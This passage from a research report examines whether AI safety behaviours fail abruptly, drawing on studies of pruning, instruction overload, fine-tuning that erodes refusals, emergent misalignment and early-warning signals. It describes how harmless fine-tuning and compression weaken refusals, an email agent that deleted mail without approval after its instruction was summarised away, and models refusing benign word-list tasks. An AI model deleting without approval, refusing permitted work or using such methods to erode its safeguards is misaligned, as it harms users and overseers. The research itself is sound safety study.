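The sharp change was in incoherent output, which rose almost sixfold. Refusals fell by 4 points between 20 and 30 per cent of weights removed and by 10 points between 30 and 50 per cent, only a slightly faster rate. Among coherent replies, refusals declined gradually throughout. The researchers tested no setting between 30 and 50 per cent, so the data can't show how steep the change was in that range. Compliance fell at 50 per cent because incoherent replies gave no usable help.

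These results can depend on the pruning method. Elluru and colleagues used Wanda, which protects weights that receive strong inputs. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 10 or 20 per cent of weights by size alone severely weakened refusals. Wang and Bagci saw a similar difference in general performance. When they removed half the weights of a Qwen model, its perplexity rose by 30 per cent with Wanda and more than a hundredfold when they removed weights by size alone.

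### How close is the measured margin to the theoretical one?

A single neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so the theoretical margin protects equally against noisy inputs and damaged weights. The finding that answers with small margins fail first therefore has a direct counterpart in the theory.

However, the two margins differ in scale. Gardner's calculation fixes the total size of the weights, a condition that *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) writes out, but log-probability margins have no fixed scale. They ranged from 11 to 42 across tasks in one Qwen model and from −1 to 17 in a Llama model, so Wang and Bagci had to standardise them within each model. Dividing a margin by the measured noise, as *The Vulnerability Window* does, is closer to the theory.

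A margin also best predicts the decision it measures. In Wang and Bagci's science questions, the margin between listed options correlated at 0.55 to 0.66 with how well an item survived compression when the model chose from a list. When the model had to write out facts, the same kind of margin barely predicted which facts compression would remove, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.13. For refusals, the relevant margin is between refusing and complying at the start of a reply. Kaya cites a comparison in which the refusals with the smallest such margins broke, although assuming random noise underestimated the number of failures.

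The connection to load is still only an analogy. In Gardner's neuron, the margin shrinks because more patterns compete for the same weights, but none of the compression experiments varied how much a model had learned before the damage. An experimenter could test the connection by training copies of one model on increasing numbers of facts and compressing them all equally. The theory predicts that the copies trained on the most facts would lose the most. A small margin need not mean that a model is near capacity. Wang and Bagci's addition tasks became more fragile with each extra number in the sum, even though the models had nothing more to store.

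## Do models break suddenly when given too many instructions?

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a longer list of instructions brings the model no closer to Gardner's limit. The list instead adds to the load on the model's working state, which consists of the intermediate results that the model computes from the text and uses to produce each new word. A prompt can still contain more instructions than a model can follow, but only experiments can show how the model then fails.

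### Hundreds of keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. A program counted how many of the words appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them.

Accuracy declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason in writing before they answer, stayed nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then got worse. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined in roughly a straight line. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and levelled off between 7 and 15 per cent.

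A threshold like o3's looks most like a transition, but a continuous one, because the slope changes while the score doesn't jump. o3's score fell from nearly 100 per cent at 150 words to 63 per cent at 500, about one point for every ten words added. The number of words it included still rose, from about 150 to about 314. By contrast, a Hopfield network past its limit recalls none of its patterns.

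Some mid-ranking models' scores varied most from run to run between 150 and 300 words, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues suspect a critical zone there. But if errors were independent, scores would also vary most when a model got about half the words right. With 200 words, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 percentage points at 50 per cent accuracy and 1.5 points at 95 per cent. Each model had only five runs per load, too few to show whether the scores form two clusters.

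The length of the reply may also have limited how many required words o3 included. With 500 required words, it wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a required one. A model that tends to write short reports will miss some required words even if it hasn't lost track of any.

Newer models can follow far more instructions at once. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The new models did so well with 500 words that the testers had to build a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. At 5,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half and GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent.

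Some of the failures at these loads had little to do with forgetting. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the task was impractical. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts, apparently because a long random list was likely to contain a suspicious combination of words, such as the names of two poisons. Each of these failures could appear as a sudden drop in a chart of average accuracy, although their causes differ.

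### Rules that get in each other's way

Including a word rarely prevents a model from including another. Rules about the form of a reply interact much more. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 such rules at random, including "output valid JSON" (a strict data format), "at most 50 words" and "cite at least two sources". Three models each followed about 96 per cent of instructions when given one at a time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 per cent and GPT-5-mini 20 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the number of instructions gives the average number followed:

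| Model | Out of 5 | Out of 16 | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

GPT-5-mini followed about four instructions whether it was given 5, 16 or 20, which looks like a fixed capacity. A sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted the declines of GPT-5-mini and Claude better than a straight line or an exponential did. Gemini's decline began at once and did not fit a sigmoid. But a sigmoid has no jump, and Anand and Chattaraj tested only seven list lengths.

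Conflicts between instructions explain part of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj kept contradictory combinations, reasoning that nobody removes them from real prompts. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 are logically impossible to satisfy, and a random list of 20 instructions contains about 12 of these on average. The JSON rule alone conflicts with nine others. If a list of 20 includes it, a model that obeys it must break about eight other rules, while a model that ignores it breaks only that one. In one reply to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so failed four other rules. A single choice can therefore cause several failures at once, even when the model has enough capacity.

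About 12 per cent of the possible pairs also failed more often than their separate success rates predict. For example, no reply had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions.

Anand and Chattaraj then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise each list, merge overlapping rules and state which rules take priority in a conflict. With 20 instructions, this raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed from 20 to 32 per cent. Gemini improved less, and Claude did not improve. A limit on the number of instructions would not by itself predict this gain, because the rewritten list made the same demands. The task can also matter more than the wording of the prompt. When the models had to write code, GPT-5-mini followed 44 per cent of 20 instructions, nearly as many as Claude.

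*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports an even steeper loss for a rule limiting the number of characters per line of code. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 per cent of the time when it was the only rule, and 20 per cent of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97 to 2 per cent. Kutomanov objects that such figures can't separate a model's limit from the greater difficulty of the combined task, because all the rules constrain the same text.

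### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

When contradictory rules are left out, accumulating errors explain most of what remains. Vasileva gave 15 models up to 12 rules at once, after a program had discarded combinations that no reply could satisfy. The average success rate per rule followed a simple formula,

72% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the number of rules. She fitted it to lists of up to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for 9 to 12 rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. Each extra rule thus removes about 8 per cent of the remaining success rate, with no break in the curve.

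Within a reply, breaking one rule did little to predict breaking another. The exceptions were mostly rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. The chance of a perfect reply is therefore roughly the product of the chances of following each rule, so it falls as rules are added. The same happens with any score that requires everything to be right. Kutomanov summarises results for GPT-4o from *When Instructions Multiply* that fit this well. With ten instructions, the model followed each one 85 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, 20 per cent of its replies would be perfect, and the measured share was 21 per cent.

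The same calculation helps with the most dramatic curve. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, mostly words to include or avoid. At 80 rules, no model wrote a perfect essay more than 2 per cent of the time, and at 120 none wrote any. If we assume that failures are independent, we can work back from the share of perfect essays to an error rate per rule:

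| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5, perfect essays | Error rate per rule | Qwen 27B, perfect essays | Error rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 0.6% | 59% | 5% |
| 20 | 75% | 1.4% | 35% | 5% |
| 40 | 24% | 3.5% | 9% | 6% |
| 80 | 0% | not known | 0.6% | 6% |

For Qwen 27B, a small model with public weights, a nearly constant error rate per rule is enough to explain the drop in its share of perfect essays from 59 per cent to almost nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the error rate more than doubles each time the list doubles, so a longer list does make it worse at following each rule. Even so, an error rate of 7 per cent at 80 rules would produce, on average, less than one perfect essay among the 160 that Eliav collected, so the count could reach zero without a sudden collapse.

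These rates are averages over rules of unequal difficulty. Every list contained the same five harder rules, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, and longer lists added easier ones. The averages could therefore understate how much harder the rules became to follow as the lists grew, especially for Qwen.

Output limits distort these curves too. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to second place among the 15 models when Vasileva raised its reply limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on feasible cases were refusals to answer. In Eliav's test, Gemini Flash did much worse with 40 or more rules when they were given as prose or a table. Many of those replies contained only the end of what seemed to be the model's private check of the rules, with no essay.

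The kind of instruction also matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 handled 5,000 keywords in Arize's test, but in Vasileva's, fewer than half of its replies were free of errors once it had seven rules, so no single number can describe its instruction capacity.

Failures can be linked. Another version of Vasileva's study also had ten models select objects from pictures according to up to eight rules. One underlying factor explained 88 per cent of the shared variation in failures, and that was how accurately the model perceived the scene. A model that misreads the picture gets everything wrong at once. But six of the ten models did not get steadily worse as rules were added, so overload was not the usual cause.

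Models may respond differently again to long lists of items. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had models analyse many texts in one prompt, for example to judge the overall mood of a set of film reviews. Performance fell slightly between 20 and 100 items and collapsed at larger numbers. The instruction stays the same as items are added, but errors on individual items also accumulate in a final answer that depends on all of them.

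### Losing the place in a text

Kutomanov designed his word-replacement test so that its rules would not interact. With a rule such as "lake → stone", the model must copy the text and change every "lake" to "stone", which affects no other rule. He collected 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini in texts of 20 to 10,240 words, with 1 to 256 rules.

He measured success by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a correct replacement and the chance of a wrong one. The log-odds were 18.8 under the easiest conditions, at the beginning of a short text with few replacements. Because some texts are harder than others, a success rate of 95 per cent needs log-odds of about 5.0, which is 13.8 lower. Each added rule lowers the log-odds by making the list longer and by coming later in it, where the model applies rules less reliably. These reductions add up to 13.8 at about 37 rules.

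The figure of 37 is therefore a sum of penalties, and Kutomanov points out that it is not the load at which the accuracy of individual replacements falls to 95 per cent. A single replacement incurs only the penalties for the list's length and its own rule's position. By his formulas, these total about 2.8 for the last of 37 rules, so under the easiest conditions the model would still apply that rule almost every time. Doubling the list cuts the odds of a correct replacement by about a third at any length up to 128 rules, so there is no sign of a sudden drop at 37.

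The density of replacements mattered far more. With eight rules and only eight different words in the text, the model got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer.

Whole answers did collapse. In 995 of 2,958 requests, the model skipped or merged lines, or stopped early, and everything after that point counted as wrong. How often this happened depended on the length of the text and the share of words to replace. Once these were fixed, the number of rules made no difference. From Kutomanov's formula we can calculate the chance of collapse:

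| Every word replaced | One word in 16 replaced | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2,000 words | about 10% |
| 200 words | 4,000 words | just over 50% |
| 400 words | 8,000 words | just over 90% |

Each answer is lost all at once, but the chance of losing it rises smoothly over a fourfold increase in length. Kutomanov suspects the model finds its place by matching the last words it wrote to the original text. Replaced words don't occur in the original, so each one breaks the match. If he is right, this is a failure of feedback, like the memorised story that became incoherent after one wrong token. He has not tested this explanation, and all his data come from one small model released in 2024.

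### Which instructions give way?

None of these experiments included a safety rule, so we have to infer how one would hold up from the other kinds of rules tested. In Vasileva's test, the success rate for a ban on a particular word was still 89 per cent of its original level with eight or more rules. Success rates fell much faster for rules that a model must keep track of throughout its reply, such as using no word twice. "Never reveal the password" resembles the word ban. "Ask before every deletion" may be more fragile, because the model has to remember it at each step.

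Kutomanov's survey of earlier work includes similar evidence from an experiment by Mittal, in which models had to follow rules about the form of a reply while doing a second, harder task. The second task hardly affected how often they obeyed prohibitions, but their success with requirements they had to meet at the end of the reply fell by up to half.

A conflicting instruction can override a prohibition, though. When Vasileva told models to avoid the letter "e" and to include the word "telephone", they always broke the ban and usually included the word. An agent with a general rule against deleting files and a specific request to clear a folder faces a similar conflict, even with only two instructions. Vasileva also warns that an attacker could bury a safety rule under many harmless ones, but she did not test this.

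### Long conversations and missing text

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, when a user first mentions suicidal intent, the model may correctly suggest a hotline, but after many messages it may give an answer that violates its safeguards. The weights that hold these safeguards stay the same throughout, and only the text that the model responds to changes. OpenAI gave no figures, so we can't tell from its statement whether the safeguards weaken gradually or suddenly, or whether the length of the conversation matters more than its content.

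Tests with harmless instructions mostly show gradual losses. Kutomanov describes a test in which three models had to obey up to six rules over 20 turns. The share of rules they obeyed fell from 81 per cent at the first turn to 64 per cent at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average. This made the prompt longer, so the models had not run out of room. They had trouble finding rules scattered over the conversation, or gave them too little weight.

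In another of the tests he describes, models had to follow a single rule over 50 turns, and their accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent. But the AI judge that scored their replies rejected 11.5 per cent of the correct ones, and nobody knows whether it made more errors as the conversations got longer.

Eliav's work on long documents shows that a model can have trouble using text that is in its prompt. He asked Claude Haiku for facts from a fictional encyclopedia of about 128,000 tokens. It answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly when the entries were in plain text, and over 80 per cent when the same entries were in prose, tables or lists with headings. Every version contained all the facts, so changing the format could help the model retrieve facts it had missed.

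Formatting can't help an instruction that is no longer in the model's input. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so when a long task approaches that limit, many agents replace the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how this affected her email agent, OpenClaw. She had told it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. By her account, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails without asking.

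The agent can follow the instruction perfectly until the summary leaves it out, after which the model no longer sees it. This loss is as abrupt as any in the report's classical models, but capacity theory isn't needed to explain it. It doesn't depend on competing instructions, so an agent with only one rule could lose that rule the same way.

A developer can tell the two problems apart by reading the exact text the model received just before it failed. If the instruction is missing, summarising removed it, and the developer can keep such instructions outside the part that the software shortens. If the instruction is there and repeating it near the end of the text restores the behaviour, the model had the rule but was not using it. In either case, a permission check in the email program would have stopped the deletions.

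## When fine-tuning breaks safety behaviour, is capacity the cause?

Chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after a developer trains them further on harmless material. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 138 such fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 100 harmless examples, and its share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6 to 75 per cent.

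The 100 examples contain too little information for a shortage of capacity to explain the loss of refusals, even though the new material competes with refusals for the same weights. If each example contained 1,000 bits of new information, together they would add 100,000 bits to a model that can hold about 16 billion. Even a completely full model would have to overwrite less than a thousandth of one per cent of its contents to store them.

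### Recognising harm and refusing it

If a model lost its refusals because it ran out of capacity, it might also have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. To check this, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect that distinction in the internal state of each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests.

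The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the model starts its answer, where the internal states for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless ones. In the versions that refused less, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38 per cent of its original size, compared with 87 per cent in the others. Across all the versions, the separation shrank further the more compliance rose, and the versions did not split into two groups. The classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. It also performed slightly worse on requests from other collections, where the versions that refused less kept 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request.

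Refusals are also too easy to restore for the model to have run out of capacity. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had damaged safety behaviour, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero. Scores on general tests mostly stayed the same, although one fell by 11 points in one model. Starting every reply with an apology, without any training, cut unsafe answers from 60 to 2 per cent in one model and from 86 to 35 per cent in another. They also copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer. This restored 97 per cent of the original margin between refusing and complying.

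The most direct evidence against a capacity limit comes from changing the training method. When Guo and colleagues taught the 8-billion-parameter model the same 100 examples through a LoRA adapter, it gave unsafe answers to 2 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 75 per cent after full training. An adapter can be merged into the existing weights without making the model larger. If the adapter learned the examples equally well, there are weight settings that hold both the examples and the refusals. Gardner's calculation determines only whether such settings exist, and here full training failed to find one.

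### A few sensitive directions

A rival explanation is the path training takes through the space of possible weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model. It cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3 per cent of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3 per cent had almost no effect.

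This makes the damage from harmless training more puzzling. A direction in weight space is a way of changing all the weights in fixed proportions, and a model with a billion weights has a billion independent directions. Suppose that 1,000 of them affect refusals. On average, only a millionth of the squared length of a random step lies in those 1,000 directions, so training on an unrelated task should hardly ever harm refusals.

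Springer and colleagues argue that training steps are not random, and that the path bends. Their explanation requires three conditions:

- *Low-rank sensitivity:* refusals depend on a few directions, and small movements along these change the model's answers a lot. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity for every direction.
- *Initial orthogonality:* the first steps of fine-tuning are almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so refusals seem safe at first.
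- *Curvature coupling:* the slope of the fine-tuning loss changes as the weights move, and later steps point partly into the sensitive directions.

The derivation treats training as a continuous movement down the slope of the fine-tuning loss. If g is the slope at the start and H describes how the slope changes from place to place, then after a short time t the weights have moved by

−t g + ½ t² H g + smaller terms.

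The first term follows the starting direction, which almost avoids the sensitive directions. The second term is the bend. If γ is the size of the bend's component in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive each direction is, the drift into these directions grows as ½γt².

The harm grows as the square of the drift. Springer and colleagues assume that the original model is at its best for refusals, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, so a small movement costs very little and a movement twice as large costs four times as much. Half the square of the drift gives

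harm ≈ γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the early harm by 16.

### A model with two weights

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Refusals depend on b but not on a, and both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.02ab. At the start, only a change in a lowers the loss, so a grows in step with time. Once a is above zero, increasing b lowers the loss too, and b grows as about 0.01t². Suppose the harm is b², measured in nats, so that a harm of 1 cuts the probability of a refusal to 37 per cent of its original value:

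| Training time | a | b | Harm | Probability of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 15 | 15 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.6% |

A developer testing the model would find refusals almost intact at time 5 and nearly gone at time 15. Yet this model stores no list of items and has no storage capacity to exceed. The probability of a refusal also falls smoothly, from 90 to 10 per cent as the training time slightly more than doubles. That is fast, but much less sudden than the collapse of a large Hopfield network.

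The law applies only to the early part of training, and the published proof does not fully establish it even there. The proof leaves an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1). Even a slight overlap between the first steps and the sensitive directions also adds harm that grows as t², which would dominate at the very start.

### How well the curvature account fits the experiments

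Springer and colleagues tested two small chat models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. In both, safe answers were sensitive mainly to weight changes in a few directions. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets, ranging from dialogue summaries to openly harmful answers, and calculated how much of each weight change lay in those directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap was clearly larger for the openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for harmless data. It was not clearly larger for a set of examples that other researchers had selected because it damaged safety. With LoRA adapters, the overlap did not clearly track the harm.

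These tests support the idea of sensitive directions but do not test the bend, because the overlap shows only where the weights ended up, and they could have got there in a straight line. Measuring the curvature coupling would have taken too much computation, and the experiments did not check whether harm grows as t⁴. Some of the paper's results also contradict its statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the larger model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after learning dialogue summaries or maths problems through an adapter.

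Guo and colleagues' measurements support only part of the first condition. In their baseline model, a single direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. But safety training had made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, whereas the t⁴ account requires them to be highly sensitive before fine-tuning. Part of this drop may be automatic, because the measure shrinks when a model is already almost certain to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one part of the last layer had risen 11-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions.

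A training method that favours flat regions of the loss reduced the damage. In a 7-billion-parameter model with extra safety training, it cut the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on 100 examples from 68 per cent to 25 per cent. The curvature of the loss therefore seems to matter, even if the details of the theory are wrong.

Timing is also a problem for the t⁴ law. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, compliance rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. If harm had grown as t⁴ throughout, it would have reached only 1/4,096 of its final value by step 25. Compliance is not the theory's measure of harm, and the law was never meant to cover a whole run. Still, if compliance had kept growing as t⁴ after step 25, it would have risen by the full 22 points by about step 31, so such growth could not have lasted longer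 than that.

### A disputed phase transition

Training on narrowly harmful material can weaken refusals and also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Researchers have claimed that emergent misalignment involves a phase transition.

Edward Turner and colleagues made the claim in 2025, using an adapter that adds only one direction to a single weight matrix. Rao, Gong and colleagues describe the proposed signature in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). It compares the line from the adapter's current weights to its weights five training steps earlier with the line from its current weights to its weights five steps later. The cosine of the angle between these lines is −1 if the adapter is moving straight ahead and +1 if it has turned back on itself. Turner and colleagues saw a sudden turn around the time misalignment appeared.

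As in the binary perceptron, a sudden change in the weights need not mean a sudden change in behaviour. Also in 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch looked for order parameters in the model's behaviour instead. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour, and that it declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A signal based on the total change would therefore mostly reflect changes other than misalignment.

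Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice caused misalignment, and the adapter's direction changed sharply at about step 200. But this change did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they trained the model on bad advice again. The adapter's direction fluctuated throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

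Another of their results was an artefact of answer length. Fine-tuning on good advice seemed to realign the model within 40 examples and even to prevent later bad advice from misaligning it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice made the model misaligned again. They measured behaviour with only eight questions and mostly used one model, so a transition could still exist elsewhere, but their results show that the proposed signature does not reliably indicate one.

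Even a confirmed transition would be a transition in training time, not in load. Schreiber and Goldstein followed a 671-billion-parameter model as it learned to write insecure code. In one run, its answers to other questions stayed normal until step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93 per cent of the task, and then got sharply worse. The model saw each example only once, so the amount of data grew with training time, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

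### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the spread of misalignment without a transition. They recorded the original model's internal state for each test question and measured its distance from the average state for the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The correlations use each model's best layer and averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so distance predicts the answer to a single question less well.

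This account treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, which should fade with distance. It fits earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who could also predict from a model's state before fine-tuning which questions would later draw misaligned answers. They tried 29 training schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved alignment without raising the training loss. The misbehaviour therefore doesn't seem to depend on training taking one particular path through weight space.

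Researchers disagree about whether there is also a general "misaligned" direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that different harmful tasks change the weights in similar directions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) traces emergent misalignment to features that represent a toxic persona. But Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated in one model. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15 per cent. When they told models to act as an evil persona, the resulting harmful answers showed no consistent relation to distance. Shared directions may exist only among similar datasets.

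The explanation closest to capacity theory is superposition, which Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) examine in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Features overlap more in narrower layers, so we would expect fine-tuning to damage safety behaviour more in narrower models.

### Evidence that would point to capacity

If lack of capacity were the cause, small models should lose safety behaviours more easily than large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite for emergent misalignment. Of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only the two with 235 and 671 billion parameters became misaligned in both of their runs. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for bad medical advice. They call this a capacity threshold, meaning a minimum model size for misalignment to appear rather than a lack of storage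 capacity. That minimum does not apply generally, because Li and colleagues produced misalignment with insecure code in models of about 30 billion parameters.

The results for refusals are mixed. Within one model family, Cao and colleagues saw compliance rise by up to 31 points at 8 billion parameters, 34 at 14 billion and 20 at 32 billion. The smaller rise in the largest model would fit a capacity limit, but it could also be because all three models had adapters of the same rank, which make up a smaller share of a larger model. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety scores initially fell faster in larger models.

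If the model is short of capacity, more new data should also do more harm. But after full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues found slightly fewer unsafe answers with 5,000 examples (71 per cent) than with 100 (75 per cent). With an adapter, the share rose from 2 to 45 per cent, but the larger dataset also meant more training steps. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 69 to 55 per cent after 100 examples and to 28 per cent after 5,000. A loss of 14 points from only 100 examples suggests that the training steps were too large for the model, as in some of the collapses during knowledge training.

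The strongest evidence that capacity is the cause would be that fuller models lose refusals sooner during fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues showed that a nearly saturated model forgets more English when it learns Spanish, but they did not test its refusals. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how full a model is and measures how well its refusals survive fine-tuning.

Such an experiment could start with copies of a small model that have memorised different numbers of random facts and then received the same refusal training. The experimenter would fine-tune all the copies on the same harmless text, with and without replay of the refusals. To separate the effect of training time from that of the amount of new data, some copies would train on a few examples many times and others on many examples once, for the same number of steps.

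If capacity is the cause, replay should protect refusals in the emptier copies but not in the fullest ones, and a larger model should hold proportionally more facts before replay stops working. If the path of training is the cause, replay should protect all the copies, and without replay they should fail after about the same number of steps. The two causes could also combine. A fuller copy may have smaller margins, so the same drift would undo more of its refusals even though it still had room for all of them.

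## Can an approaching collapse be forecast or monitored?

A developer might see the failure of a safety behaviour coming without knowing whether it will fail because the model has run out of storage capacity or because of the path that training takes. Whether there is a warning depends on the kind of change. Physicists often compare a system to a ball in a bowl, where small random pushes keep the ball moving and the slope brings it back to the bottom.

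### Changes with and without warning

If we picture the system's state as a ball resting in a bowl, the bowl gets flatter before a continuous transition. The time the ball takes to return after a push and the variance of its position are both proportional to 1/a, where a is the bowl's steepness. At a quarter of the original steepness, the ball takes four times as long to return and typically strays twice as far. Both effects keep growing as the transition approaches, so repeated measurements can detect it in advance.

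A jump between two stable states may give no warning. Here a ridge separates the ball's bowl from a neighbouring one, which becomes the deeper of the two as the load rises. The ball's own bowl can keep its shape, so the ball's movements don't reveal the change. A Hopfield network passes such a point at a load of about 0.05, with no noticeable change in recall.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed an abrupt and a continuous transition in a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. With standard attention, the best solution jumps at about 300 training sequences from attending equally to all tokens to attending mostly to the previous one. They conclude that nothing observable gives advance warning of this jump. With linear attention, the layer starts using its context through a continuous transition, then gradually shifts to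 copying. Growing fluctuations should precede the continuous transition. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched the predictions for both types of attention.

Lavie and colleagues did not test fluctuations as a warning signal, and such a signal could raise false alarms. They think large fluctuations caused a temporary mismatch between theory and experiment during the gradual shift to copying, which is not a phase transition. They also studied how a one-layer network gains a behaviour, not how a large model loses one.

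### How a vanishing state gives itself away

The Hopfield collapse at a load of 0.138 is a third case, in which the bowl holding the ball disappears. The bottom of the bowl is the stable solution close to the stored pattern, and the top of the ridge is the unstable solution with a lower overlap. As the load rises, the two solutions approach each other and the slope between them flattens, so recovery from small disturbances should slow down.

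The solutions meet at the peak of the curve of load against y. Near a smooth peak, the load falls in proportion to the square of the distance in y from the peak. The gap between the solutions therefore shrinks in proportion to √(α_c − α), and so does the steepness of the bowl. In the simplest continuous transition, the steepness shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the critical load, so it falls to a quarter of its starting value when a quarter of that distance is left. Before a Hopfield collapse, it falls that far only when a sixteenth of the distance is left, so the warning comes later.

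We can estimate the slowdown by treating each pass through the equations for the resting state as one round of updating. This simplifies how crosstalk builds up, so the numbers are only approximate:

| Load | Units wrong at rest | Share of a small disturbance left after one round | Rounds to shrink it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.34% | 46% | 3 |
| 0.13 | 0.64% | 65% | 5 |
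| 0.135 | 0.96% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.137 | 1.2% | 89% | 20 |

Recovery speed can locate the collapse, although extrapolating from how many units were wrong missed it. Each round removes 78 per cent of a disturbance at a load of 0.10 and 54 per cent at 0.12. By the square-root rule, the square of this share should fall linearly with load and reach zero at the limit. The squares are 0.61 and 0.29, and the line through them reaches zero at a load of 0.138.

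This forecast only works if one already knows that a stable state is about to disappear, since a continuous transition would need a different curve. Larger disturbances can also end recall before the load reaches its limit. In the same approximation, the network recovers from any overlap above 0.86 at a load of 0.10, but needs an overlap above 0.93 at a load of 0.13.

### What each signal requires

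Recovery is one of several signals a developer could monitor:

| Signal | What the tester needs | How early it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Outputs only | Often late. A Hopfield network still has 98% of its units right just before the collapse |
| Margin | Scores for the competing answers | Early in a single neuron, where it shrinks long before the first error |
| Spread across seeds or prompts | Many training runs, or many prompts with separate scores | Early before a continuous transition. Before a jump, perhaps only in the narrow zone where some runs have already failed |
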